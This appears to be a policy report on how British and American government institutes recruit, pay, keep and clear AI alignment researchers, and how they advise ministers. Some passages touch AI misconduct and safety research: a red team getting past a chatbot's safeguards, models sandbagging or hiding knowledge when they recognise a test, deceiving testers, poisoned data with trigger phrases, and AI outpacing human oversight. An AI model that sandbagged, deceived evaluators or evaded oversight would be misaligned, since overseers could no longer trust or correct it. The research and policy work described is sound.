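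Sponsors can also meet grant holders during a project to discuss findings. At the end, the AI Security Institute reviews a report on whether the project delivered what it promised. Some of the people who ran the fund have left for Resolution, so the staff who judge the final reports may not be the ones who helped shape the proposals.

### AISI's researchers as advisers

The fastest public advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI) was its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published six days after the model was announced. AISI found continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The trade association techUK noted in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) that the model was substantially more capable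 at cyber-attacks than any AISI had tested before.

In the open letter *AI cyber threats*, dated 15 April, ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis (2026) warned companies that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The ministers might well have written it without AISI, because Anthropic had already said that the model was dangerous. But their own department's staff had tested the model, so they didn't have to rely on the company's word.

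For much of 2026, Jade Leung was the most direct link between AISI and the prime minister, holding senior posts with both. She kept both posts when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July, but gave them up at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course". Cohen and Levinthal had warned companies against depending on one go-between, because a single expert can't make up for colleagues who don't understand the subject.

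Members of Parliament have waited longer for AISI's advice. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI has been careful in public to keep evidence apart from policy. Its parent department, DSIT, described AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI as "not intended to make policy recommendations" (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

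### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's most direct known advice to a prime minister is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, also quotes them as seeing "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and "no reliable evidence" that the same methods would be enough for much more powerful models.

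The worry about self-improvement is that a better AI system can do more of the research that produces the next one. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the point at which this process needs no human intervention.

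Partial automation could cause problems before then. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter describes what may happen if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would have to use other models to check the work, and any errors those models missed could affect later generations. For example, a model might write a faulty test for deception, a second model might approve it, and the company would then use it on the next model it trained.

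The figures in the letter came largely from the developers. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was overseeing nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Inc. Russia reports that the directors acknowledged that they depended on such figures. They also said that progress might be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results.

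Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and read its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
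2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first aim is close to a description of alignment and control. Burnham also asked companies to work with AISI, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He announced no new money for alignment research. His office pointed to £500 million in the Budget, but that was for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

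It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter. A cyber-attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". That seems about right. Burnham's office said he had also been talking to AISI in the preceding days, so the letter may mostly have put in writing what he had already heard.

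### Whether a small group would be enough

An institute with 15 evaluators, five well-read advisers and no research programme could have produced the Mythos assessment, given the same access. It could also have supplied much of the evidence behind Burnham's warning. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to AISI's measurements of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. The length of those tasks had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five. These measurements are evaluation, as is most of AISI's published advice. A careful adviser could have collected the developers' figures on automated research.

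The sentence about safety techniques is harder. An adviser has to know what reliable evidence would look like to say that none exists. AISI's alignment researchers had worked on this when they tried to write a safety case and listed what was missing. De Zoete came to AISI from business and advising Rishi Sunak on AI, so he presumably relied on the staff for this judgement. The imaginary institute could ask academics instead. Outside scientists led by Yoshua Bengio already write an international report on AI safety for governments, though AISI provides its secretariat.

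AISI sent the letter five months after Resolution's launch, when several of AISI's alignment theorists had left or were leaving. Perhaps government doesn't need to employ theorists to give such advice. Or perhaps AISI was using knowledge the theorists had left behind, which will go out of date. AISI also still had other staff who study alignment, so the theorists' departure doesn't settle whether government needs its own researchers for this work.

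The best counterexample to the Bell Report is DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, which funded the forerunner of the internet. DARPA has no laboratories. Its programme managers, of whom there are about 100, choose and supervise other people's projects. They mostly come from universities, companies and government laboratories, and stay for three to five years. So a government can buy research well through people who aren't currently doing any, provided they did some recently. The armed forces' own laboratories also help DARPA by managing many of its contracts.

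A government could copy this for alignment, but it would have fewer people to choose from. Many of those with recent experience work for the developers whose claims the government wants to check. The knowledge of anyone it hired would also go out of date quickly. A programme manager who stopped doing research in 2023, for example, would have missed most of the work on models that reason at length before they answer.

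Finding enough sponsors is also a problem. If each sponsor took five of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals, AISI would have needed about 20 sponsors, as many people as the imaginary institute has in total. Outside reviewers could do some of the work, as they do for most research funders. But in a small field many of them would be the applicants' rivals or collaborators, and few would spend weeks helping a stranger fix a budget.

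A small group would therefore be good enough for testing models and for most briefings. It would be weaker at buying open-ended alignment research and at judging a developer's claim to have aligned a model, because the hard part of both is noticing what evidence is missing. At the illustrative £230,000 a year for a senior government researcher, 15 alignment researchers would cost about £3.5 million a year, or 5% of AISI's budget. That is reasonable for a government that gives out £27 million in alignment grants, even if the 15 never prove a theorem, as long as they have time to keep doing research. It would make much less sense for Canada to hire such a team just to supervise its four Alignment Project grants, which cost C$660,000 in their first year.

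## Pay, recruitment and loss of researchers

AISI could afford 15 alignment researchers, but it would have to persuade them to join when most people with the right experience could earn several times as much at an AI company. Many of its staff have turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express, and some call their time there a "tour of duty", a phrase people tend to use for a job they expect to leave.

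### What each employer pays

In 2026, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at five levels, paying from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance. At the lowest level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is £25,150 to £35,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The base figures look like ordinary pay for middle-ranking officials, so the allowance lifts AISI's pay above normal civil service rates. Other departments also pay extra for technical skills, under a shared framework for digital and data jobs, but AISI keeps its research jobs outside that framework because they need deep expertise in advanced AI.

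The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that the allowance is part of regular pay and that staff can spend it as they like. The only difference from base salary is that the allowance does not count towards the employer's pension contribution. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. The same percentage of the full £145,000, including the allowance, would be about £42,000.

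AISI's highest salaries have not risen since at least mid-2025. The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025), an advertisement for someone to manage the alignment team, offered the same total salaries at the three highest levels as AISI did in 2026. By then officials' base pay at the top level had risen by £5,835, but the researchers' allowance had fallen by the same amount, so only the pension contribution grew, by about £1,700. The £145,000 ceiling may reflect civil service pay controls more than what AI researchers are worth. In 2018 the Treasury began to require ministerial approval for new civil service salaries of £150,000 or more.

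CAISI's researchers are federal employees, and US law caps most federal scientists' salaries at a level tied to the pay of senior political appointees, which is $197,200 for 2026. A few senior scientific posts can pay up to about $228,000. Agencies can also offer recruitment and retention bonuses, usually worth up to a quarter of salary, but total annual pay normally can't exceed about $253,000.

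These limits don't apply at the 16 contractor-run DOE laboratories, because the scientists there work for the contractor. The government still funds their pay, so DOE reviews each contractor's pay scales, and a separate law caps reimbursement for any one employee. That cap was $646,000 for 2024, far more than most scientists earn. Livermore's recent advertisements for machine-learning scientists have mostly offered between $120,000 and $225,000.

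| Employer | Pay for research staff | Date | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) | 2026 | AISI's own scale, within Treasury rules |
| CAISSI | Up to $197,200 for most scientists, before bonuses | 2026 | Federal law |
| DOE laboratories | Roughly $120,000 to $225,000 at Livermore | 2024 to 2025 | The contractor, with the department's review |
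| Developers | Roughly $300,000 upwards in Anthropic's US advertisements for alignment researchers, plus shares | 2025 | The company |

The figures for Livermore and Anthropic are approximate, and they come from job advertisements, which give a pay range but not where most people fall within it. The gap between the developers and everyone else is still too large for this to matter much.

AISI's top salary is almost the same in dollars as the ordinary limit on US government pay, so pay limits can't explain why the British institute has grown so much larger. Budget explains more of the difference. If every CAISI employee earned $190,000 and cost another 35% in benefits and taxes, its $10 million a year would pay for about 39 people and leave nothing for computers or other expenses. If Congress abolished the pay limit without raising the budget, CAISI could offer higher salaries only by hiring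 fewer people.

AISI's pay also compares better with university pay than with pay at AI companies in San Francisco. A British postdoctoral researcher on about £45,000 would get a rise of more than 40% by joining AISI at the lowest level. This should make it fairly easy to hire promising people soon after their doctorates, and much harder to hire those who could lead a team.

Salary figures also leave out shares, which can be worth much more. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, $50,000 of shares from early 2023 would have grown to about $11 million, before allowing for the new shares the company issued in between. No government can match that, so raising AISI's salary ceiling by £30,000 probably wouldn't win over anyone choosing between the institute and Anthropic,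 but it might persuade a few existing staff to stay for a third or fourth year.

### Why people join anyway

Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads AISI's red team. After Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. At a large developer, he would probably have waited longer to run a team whose work the companies' own safety staff take seriously. In its job advertisements, AISI promises that talented people will "own important problems early", and offers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and five days a year for learning.

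Senior people join for different reasons. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explained to colleagues considering a similar move why he took his first government job after ten years in AI. He argued that coordination was important and under-resourced. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives most weight to how directly research there turns into policy and to how many senior decision-makers want to understand AI. He wrote both pieces partly to attract recruits, but he also gave up a job at Google DeepMind for these reasons, which is better evidence of his motives than the pieces themselves.

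Someone who takes a large pay cut because government seems the best place to reduce the risks from AI may leave once another place seems better. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, was head of safety at the American centre from 2024 to 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the risk of an AI takeover within three years as "high". Higher federal pay might not have kept Christiano, whose main job is now to lead the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

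### Nationality, vetting and publication

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. Its policy and operations staff have to meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or the right to settle in the UK. The exception for technical staff probably helps AISI recruit more than a modest pay rise would, because so much of the field's talent is in California.

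US rules are stricter. Federal agencies can normally appoint only citizens and nationals to permanent civil service jobs, which excludes many people who earned doctorates in machine learning at American universities. The DOE laboratories can employ foreign scientists on unclassified work, which is another advantage of having a contractor as the employer.

Security vetting is a bigger obstacle at AISI than nationality. Every recruit to the Red Team needs a basic check and a criminal record check, and AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. That check and the clearance for regular access to secret material both usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California for a two-year job may therefore become eligible for clearance at about the time they leave.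 Without it, they could still study debate or attack a chatbot's safeguards, but they would be much less useful for threat research that depends on the intelligence agencies.

Researchers may also worry about whether they can publish. Scientists who expect to return to a university in two years need papers that future colleagues can read. AISI promises "opportunities to publish", and its staff publish a lot, including the work on debate and data poisoning, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The risk is small for theorists, since proofs rarely contain anything dangerous, but someone who finds ways around safeguards might spend a year on work that a future employer will never see. CAISSI is even less attractive in this respect because it stopped publishing its research in 2026.

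### How many have come and gone

In mid-2023, when Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce that became AISI, Nitarshan Rajkumar was its department's only full-time researcher on the most advanced AI. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by June 2026. Its total headcount is less clear. The Indian Express reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed over 100 technical staff in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams.

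Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years of advising on technology policy, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). AISI's headcount shows that it has hired much faster than it has lost people, but turnover could still be high. Neither its *About* page nor its *Careers* page gives the number of people who leave each year. AISI could publish that figure without revealing anything sensitive, and it would be more useful than a list of well-known names.

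Turnover at the top has been high. The *About* page named five leaders in June 2026. By the end of November, three of them had left the posts it listed:

- Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* had reported his appointment in place of Oliver Ilott. De Zoete and Burnikell are now joint directors.
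- Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair.
- Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left to help found Resolution.

Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who was a research director at AISI, has also left. When AISI advertised for a manager for its alignment team in mid-2025, it offered coaching from "people like Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal". Both left within about 17 months of that summer, as did several of the theorists the new manager was supposed to manage.

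The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) mentions departures from CAISSI as well, and describes the centre as tiny. CAISSI has lost Christiano as head of safety and has had no permanent leader since a director resigned in 2026. In a centre that small, two or three resignations can end a line of research.

The AI Security Institute's vacancies give some idea of what it has tried to replace. On 12 October 2026, it listed eight openings, four of which were open invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. Two of the other four were in alignment: a researcher for the red team's alignment group, and a lead for work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. The second job sounds more practical than the theoretical work Irving's team had done, though a job title is weak evidence of a change in direction.

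By 23 November, the *Careers* page listed no open technical roles. AISI may have filled them or been recruiting privately. It could also have been waiting for new directors to settle their plans, or for ministers to decide how to spend the £120 million announced in October. If its only problem had been a shortage of good applicants, it would normally have kept advertising, so the empty list suggests that something else was also holding up recruitment, at least for those weeks.

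### What the state loses when researchers leave

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, attributes AISI's success partly to its access to talented people and says the government should protect that access. It also says the UK must both "retain" and "constantly refresh" its expertise. These aims conflict when the number of jobs is fixed, because hiring someone from a developer then requires someone else to leave.

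People who worry about departures say AISI loses knowledge that it paid for but never recorded. A researcher who shaped a grant proposal knows which of its assumptions seemed doubtful at the time. One who spent a year attacking a company's safeguards knows which engineer there will take a report seriously. Successors can read the files, but they have to rebuild most of this knowledge themselves.

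Replacing researchers also takes money and time. Suppose a researcher costs £230,000 a year and needs four months to become fully useful. The government spends about £77,000 on those months, which is a sixth of the total it spends on the researcher if they stay for two years and a twelfth if they stay for four. With 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, AISI would need 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. Interviewing five candidates three times each for every job would take 750 interviews a year, and experienced researchers would have to conduct many of them. If staff stayed for four years on average, AISI would need half as many recruits and interviews.

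On a more optimistic view, former staff take AISI's methods with them. A university that hires one gets someone who knows how to test a model under time pressure and what ministers ask about. Former staff may also recommend AISI to their students, and some may return to the institute themselves. AISI also helped bring together the founders of Resolution, which may do more alignment theory than the institute could have done itself.

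Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI, and Christiano had spent four years at OpenAI before he joined the American centre. Each government got about two years of work from a researcher whom companies had trained at great expense. Both men have continued as advisers, which keeps some of the connection at little cost, though Christiano's seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation complicates his advice to a centre that tests OpenAI's models.

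Departures do little harm to most published research, but they are more likely to weaken the government's ability to judge other people's work, which depends on having experts on staff when a minister needs advice. A former chief scientist can answer a difficult question by telephone, but he can't notice that an official has misunderstood a safety case in a meeting he didn't attend. The loss is also greater when several people leave together, as they did from AISI's alignment theory team. If they had left one at a time over three years, each could have trained a successor.

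### Secondments, fellowships and longer jobs

A government could plan for the many good researchers who will only come for a short time. On a secondment, someone works in government while their usual employer keeps their job open and normally keeps paying them, with the government covering some or all of the cost. AISI takes some staff this way and others on consulting contracts. Secondments suit professors particularly well, because few will resign a permanent post to try working in government.

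Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a US federal agency can borrow people from universities, some nonprofits and the contractor-run national laboratories for two years, with an extension to four. The home institution continues to set their salary, so federal pay limits don't apply in the usual way. CAISI could borrow an alignment researcher from a university or an AI specialist from Livermore. Companies aren't eligible, so someone at Anthropic would have to resign or take unpaid leave to work there.

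The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, has used these arrangements for decades to bring in scientists who help choose its grants. The scientists can spend up to 50 days a year on their own research, which keeps their knowledge current and makes it easier to return to their home institutions. The foundation's inspector general calculated in 2013 that each borrowed scientist cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee would have. For alignment researchers, that extra cost would still be small compared with what developers pay.

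Fellowships and fixed terms bring in younger people, who have less to give up. But they may spend the first part of a one-year fellowship learning the job and the last part looking for another. Two years is a more sensible minimum, and an agency could offer the best fellows a permanent job halfway through, before a company makes them an offer.

Much practical alignment work fits into a stay of that length. AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A well-designed experiment, such as the study of poisoned training data, can be finished in months, so a visitor can write it up before leaving. New models also come out so often that someone with recent experience at a developer may be more useful in their first year than a colleague who has spent five years in government.

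The Alignment Project took nearly seven months to get from launch to awards, so a sponsor who joined at the start would need to stay for about 19 months to supervise even a one-year project to its end. Long-running measurements also need staff continuity. If the people who score a model's performance change every year, an apparent trend may partly reflect changes in scoring. For this work, a permanent engineer who maintains the tests could be more valuable than a famous scientist on a fellowship.

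Theory takes the longest. Eight years passed between the first proposal for debate and the corrected proof of the prover-estimator version. Irving worked on the problem for three employers in that time, and he can continue at Resolution. The research needed people who would stay with the problem for years, but they could continue it after changing employers because they published their findings. A government that wants such theory could support the same person for a decade while employing them for no more than two or three years.

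Alignment research that relies on government secrets is much harder to move out of government. A researcher who studies how a hostile state might hide behaviour in a model can't take the intelligence reports to a nonprofit, and a successor from abroad may wait two years for clearance to read them. If a government pays extra to keep some of its alignment researchers for five or ten years, it should start with those who do this work.

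## Classified work and secure facilities

Most alignment researchers never need to see classified information. Those who do must have a security clearance, which the government grants after checking their background and deciding to trust them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Classification and Security*, access also requires an official decision that the person needs the information for their work, so a clearance doesn't give access to everything at its level.

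### Clearance and nuclear secrets

Most US agencies classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. DOE has its own two clearances, Q and L, and the name Q dates from the 1940s. The government later standardized the background checks but kept the separate names, according to ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023). Q now requires about the same check as Top Secret, and L about the same as Secret.

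The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and the production of material for them, as Restricted Data. Ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the National Academies explain that DOE treats Restricted Data as "born classified", so it is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody in government helped produce it.

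A chatbot that worked out a detail of a weapon from public physics papers might therefore produce a state secret before anyone read its answer. Courts have hardly tested this reading of the law. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

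The law makes it hard for a company to test its own models for nuclear risks. A tester has to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and the people who can do this reliably mostly have clearances. Even deciding whether a document contains Restricted Data requires someone trained and appointed by an agency, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010). A developer's staff might have to ask the government whether a model's confident answer would help anyone build a bomb.

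### Which work needs secrecy

AI developers often keep unclassified research secret. A developer can show an unreleased model to a professor who has no security clearance but signs a confidentiality agreement. Classification is much stricter, because disclosing classified information can be a crime and the developer can't waive the rules.

| Work | Usual need for secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as debate | None | Outsiders can find errors in a published proof |
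| Interpretability on open models | None | Anyone can already download the model |
| Tests for deception in an unreleased model | A confidentiality agreement and secure computers | The model is valuable and a rival or a hostile state might steal it |
| Questions for testing future models | Testers keep some of them back | Developers may train on published ones, even by accident |
| Attacks on safeguards | A delay before publication | The developer needs time to fix the fault |
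| Work on flaws in widely used software | A delay, and sometimes clearance | Criminals could use the flaw before anyone repairs it |
| Tests that involve nuclear weapons design | Clearance | US law requires it |
| Research on what a hostile state may have hidden in a model | Clearance for the intelligence, often none for the detection method | The reports could reveal how an agency got them |

Researchers can often replace dangerous material with something harmless. To study sandbagging, they could invent a branch of chemistry, teach it to a model, and train the model to hide what it has learned. Anyone could then read about the experiment and repeat it.

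Eventually, though, someone has to try the method on the real subject. If a model gives poor answers about nuclear weapons, it may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to help, as its developer intended, or it may be withholding what it knows because it has recognised a test. Only the last would be an alignment problem, and telling the three apart takes both a weapons specialist and someone who understands how models deceive. This is probably the best argument for having a few alignment researchers with security clearances.

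### Classified testing in the United States

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, divided testing between the two departments for five years. DOE would lead nuclear and radiological tests, whether classified or not. Commerce would lead unclassified tests for other threats, including autonomy and loss of control, the areas closest to alignment. Commerce would also negotiate with companies for access for both departments, and DOE would brief cleared Commerce staff on its classified findings. The agreement was not legally binding and provided no money.

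Three months later, the American institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Ten DOE laboratories joined at the start, along with NIH, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department, including its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes and breaks codes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects, from nuclear and chemical weapons to critical infrastructure. The list doesn't mention deception or loss of control, though it ends with "and more". By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

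That month CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments" but do not require it. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to slides that NIST (2026) had presented in March, CAISI shares the results confidentially with developers, who can use them to improve their safeguards, and the taskforce passes findings to national security agencies.

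In June President Trump gave the NSA a larger role through Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before anyone else outside the company gets it. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House introduced the review in August without publishing the standards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to every model.

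These tests measure what a model can do, so they will reveal little about its alignment. A model that breaks into a bank only when told to could get the same score as one that might do it unprompted.

### A nuclear classifier for Claude

The most successful exchange between classified and open work so far may be a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working with Anthropic in April 2024, partly on how to use Claude safely in top secret settings. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.

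Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they settled on testing the classifier with invented conversations based on examples from NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of conversations at more than 300. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall.

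These percentages imply that about 73% of the test conversations were about weapons, whereas real users hardly ever ask how to build one. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80 (0.99^80). If users had a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them were dangerous, the same classifier would flag about 95 of the dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones.

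When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The company has not published an error rate for real conversations, which would be a better guide than the 96%.

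The classifier guards against misuse and does not align Claude. But an alignment team with access to classified information could use the same method. If an intelligence agency learned that a hostile state had planted trigger phrases in public training data, the agency could give developers a tool to find the phrases without revealing its source.

### AISI and the British agencies

AISI is better placed than its American counterpart to bring alignment researchers and intelligence staff together, since it employs more alignment researchers and has worked closely with intelligence staff. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership whose members include GCHQ.

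The NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Anthropic's Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The arrangement saves the agencies from negotiating separately with each developer. But it could make developers more cautious about lending models for safety tests, if they worry that the models will be used for intelligence work.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can keep much of its research outside classified settings because not all of its jobs require vetting. Jobs that involve exploitable flaws can be much more restrictive. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a two-year post in offensive security, the study of how to attack computer systems, at a salary of about £45,500 to £51,500. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, which usually requires ten years of residence. Few people who could do alignment research on such flaws would be eligible,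 and even fewer would also accept the salary.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that they could in principle manage without one, but he couldn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. In his scheme, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but only someone who knows the primes can unscramble it. The scheme is safe because factoring the product is hard, and the same difficulty protects the dishonest debater in the obfuscated arguments problem. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method in 1974.

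American academics who knew nothing of GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until December 1997, a few weeks after the death of James Ellis, one of the discoverers. By then the academics' version was protecting payments on the web.

GCHQ's staff worked out public-key cryptography three or four years before academics published it, so secret in-house experts can lead a field. But the agency made little use of the idea, partly because the computers of the time were too slow, and nearly all the benefit came from the people who published. The academics also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and GCHQ's staff seem to have missed them. Secrecy would be even more wasteful in alignment, because a government could use a secret code itself, but a secret method for training honest models would do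 nothing until developers adopted it.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a better example of the value of secret expertise. IBM designed this cipher in the early 1970s, and NIST's predecessor asked the NSA to help assess it. The cipher uses eight tables to replace short strings of bits with others. If the tables are badly chosen, an attacker can encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a particular way and work out the key from patterns in the differences between the results. IBM's designers discovered this attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, in 1974, but the NSA already knew about it. The agency helped strengthen the tables and had IBM keep the reasons secret.

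Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. To break DES with it, they would have had to get the target to encrypt about 140 trillion (2^47) messages of their choosing. Some other ciphers were far easier to break, because their designers hadn't known about the attack.

So DES users were protected from an attack they had never heard of. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, and in 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 found one in under three days by trying one key after another. Because nobody would explain the tables, academics spent years wondering whether the agency had deliberately weakened them. It had not, but the worry was reasonable. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its standards after reports that the NSA had put a back door in it.

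A government alignment team could help a developer the same way, by telling it to change one step of its training without saying why. This worked for DES because the cipher stayed the same for decades and anyone could attack the finished design. Developers replace their models every few months. If they don't know what a change was for, they may remove it from the next model or keep it after it has stopped working.

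### What secrecy costs

Classified projects exclude many foreign researchers. Chapter 605 of the U.S. Code requires a background investigation for everyone who works around Restricted Data at a weapons laboratory. It also lists China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as "covered foreign nations", whose citizens face extra restrictions there. Many machine-learning researchers at American universities are Chinese. An alignment team at Livermore would therefore have fewer people to choose from than one at Lawrence Berkeley, which does no classified research.

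Fewer people can check classified work. Three theorists found an error in AISI's debate theorem, which they would probably never have seen if AISI had classified it. Governments can arrange some review in secret. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's warheads, and JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised on American defence work since 1960. But the nuclear weapons programme has built up a large body of cleared specialists over 80 years, while alignment has very few. A reviewer who learned alignment only from classified reports would also miss most of the field.

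In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the secret standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The 16 contractor-run DOE laboratories have the same legal status, so a similar arrangement could cover classified tests for deception.

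Developers may also be unable to use what the government finds. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with them, as Senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 12 of 100 classified tasks, but its developer learns only that it failed. The engineers wouldn't know whether to change the reward, the training data or the monitoring. They also couldn't repeat the test, so retraining might make the model's deception harder to spot.

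After reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings, Budd supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published results help later researchers. He also noted that by publishing its tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws. A government could publish most results of this kind and withhold only the details that would help an attacker. For alignment research, that seems a better starting point than classifying a whole project because one part is dangerous.

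### Secure computers for open research

A secure building can be useful even if the research inside it isn't secret. A developer that fears theft might refuse to let a university keep a copy of an unreleased model but allow a DOE laboratory to keep one on an isolated computer. Outside researchers could visit, run their experiments and publish the results once the developer had checked that the paper revealed nothing about how to copy the model. However, collecting several companies' models would make a government a more attractive target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order already creates this risk by concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems.

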